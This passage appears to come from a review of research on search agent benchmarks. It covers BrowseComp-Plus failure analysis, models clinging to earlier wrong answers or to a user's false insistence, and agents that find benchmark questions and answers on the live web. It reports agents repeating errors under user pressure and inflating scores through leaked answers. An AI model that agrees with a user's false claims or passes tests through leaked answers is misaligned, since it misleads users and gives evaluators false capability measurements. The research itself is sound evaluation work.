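
With a fixed collection of documents, researchers can change one part of a system at a time. For example, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a word-matching search engine and 70.1% with a neural one. On the live web, someone could easily attribute such a gain to a better language model.

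The collection is easier to search than the web because every page in it came from a search related to one of the questions. *CORE* (2026) also uses a version that pairs the same questions with a general web collection of about 553 million documents.

Liu and colleagues used the gold pages to find out why agents fail. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search engine, and accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%. For five of the six, just over half to two thirds of the errors came on questions where the agent never found a gold page. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, made slightly more than half of its errors after it had found a gold page, although its accuracy (69.2%) was about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's (68.6%).

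Not all of these errors are failures of reasoning. A gold page counts as found if it appears in the agent's search results, even if the agent sees only the first 512 tokens and never opens the page. Some answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in format.

Agents that searched more did not answer more accurately. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy with a median of 33. The extra searches are probably more a result of failure than a cause of it, because an agent that can't find the answer keeps looking.

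### Searching for a remembered answer

On 366 questions, some of the six agents found a gold page and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. *LiveBrowseComp* found that models can answer a substantial share of BrowseComp questions without searching, although these results seem to suggest that agents rarely answer from memory.

The two results are compatible if agents search for answers they already suspect. An agent that remembers a name can put it in a query, find the gold page at once, and appear to be good at searching. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate search skill from knowing what to search for.

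*LiveBrowseComp* tested this by removing all the supporting pages from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Without search, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the reduced collection, the average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models evidently abandoned many right answers when their searches found no support for them.

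The paper treats this as a failure, but these scores don't separate models that switched to a wrong answer from models that declined to give an unsupported one. Switching to a wrong answer is a failure, but a test of evidence may need to reward declining.

The queries also suggest guessing. In more than half of them, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But testing a hypothesis is a reasonable way to search, so a query based on a guess is a problem only if the agent ignores evidence against the guess.

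The benchmark's new questions about obscure recent facts show how much prior knowledge helps. Eleven models with web search scored 28.0% to 43.2% on them, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, so the new questions are probably not harder to research.

### Correcting an earlier error

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether evidence can change a model's mind. They asked four open models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without any text and kept the wrong answers. They then asked each question again, with the model's own wrong answer already in the conversation, and supplied one of four kinds of evidence:

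- none
- neutral, meaning text on a similar topic that contains neither the right answer nor the model's wrong one
- partial, from evidence pages that don't contain the right answer
- complete, from all the evidence pages, with the right answer somewhere in the text

The wrong answer appeared as a hesitant guess by the model, a confident statement by the model, or a claim that the user insisted on and asked the model to confirm. Another version left out the wrong answer. The study covered 709 questions and 26,665 test conditions.

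The table shows how often models repeated their error after the confident statement, as a percentage of the responses that gave a definite answer.

| Model | No evidence | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.5 | 65.9 | 37.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.6 | 82.6 | 43.7 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 76.9 | 41.0 | 3.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 97.3 | 90.1 | 75.8 | 27.6 |

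When the text contained the answer, three of the four models almost always dropped the error, but Nemotron often kept it. With complete evidence, Nemotron's accuracy was 73.2% without the earlier answer, 57.2% after the confident statement and 40.3% when the user insisted.

An earlier guess also made models less likely to decline to answer. With neutral evidence and no earlier answer in the conversation, Gemma declined to answer 383 questions. After the confident statement, it gave the earlier wrong answer to 160 of these.

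User pressure affected gpt-oss-120b differently. When the user insisted on a false claim and asked the model to confirm it, accuracy with complete evidence fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, mostly because the model declined to answer and less often because it agreed. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, since the claim was false. The "complete" evidence may also have had gaps, because it had to contain the answer but not every step needed to reach it.

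In a smaller experiment, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched for the evidence themselves, on 25 and 26 questions. When the researchers put a gold page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a page that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked better, raising accuracy over ordinary search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Nemotron would probably have gained more if it had stopped searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit and returned no answer.

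In a side experiment, a grading error produced a false effect of this kind. All 800 of a small model's responses were correct, but the grading program accepted 154 of 400 when the wrong answer was absent from the conversation and none of 400 when it was present. The program rejected every answer followed by a source marker, even though the prompt had asked for one, and the model added the marker more often when the wrong answer was present.

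### Finding the benchmark's answers online

An agent that searches the live web may find the benchmark's questions, sometimes with their answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of search result: those that only point to sites hosting benchmarks, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. They looked for all three in the searches that Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, ran on six medical benchmarks.

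The agent found a web page with the answer for about 24% of the questions tested from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions that many websites copy. On the other five benchmarks, it found such pages for between 1% and 8% of questions. Its tentative answers on MedMCQA were correct 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after. The first figure is low partly because steps without a tentative answer counted as wrong.

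The effect on the final scores was smaller. The agent scored 87.3% on MedMCQA, and leaving out the questions whose answers it had found would lower this to about 85%. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. But they count only 3 of those 149 questions for which the agent found the answers, which could add at most two points to the score. The 4% figure probably comes from comparing questions with and without benchmark sites in their search results, and these groups may differ in difficulty.

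Commercial agents also find benchmark answers online. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it hardly needed those pages. On a harder benchmark, the same rate of exposure could raise a score far more.

Restricting an agent to trusted sources doesn't always prevent it from finding benchmark answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the 100 MedQA answers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.
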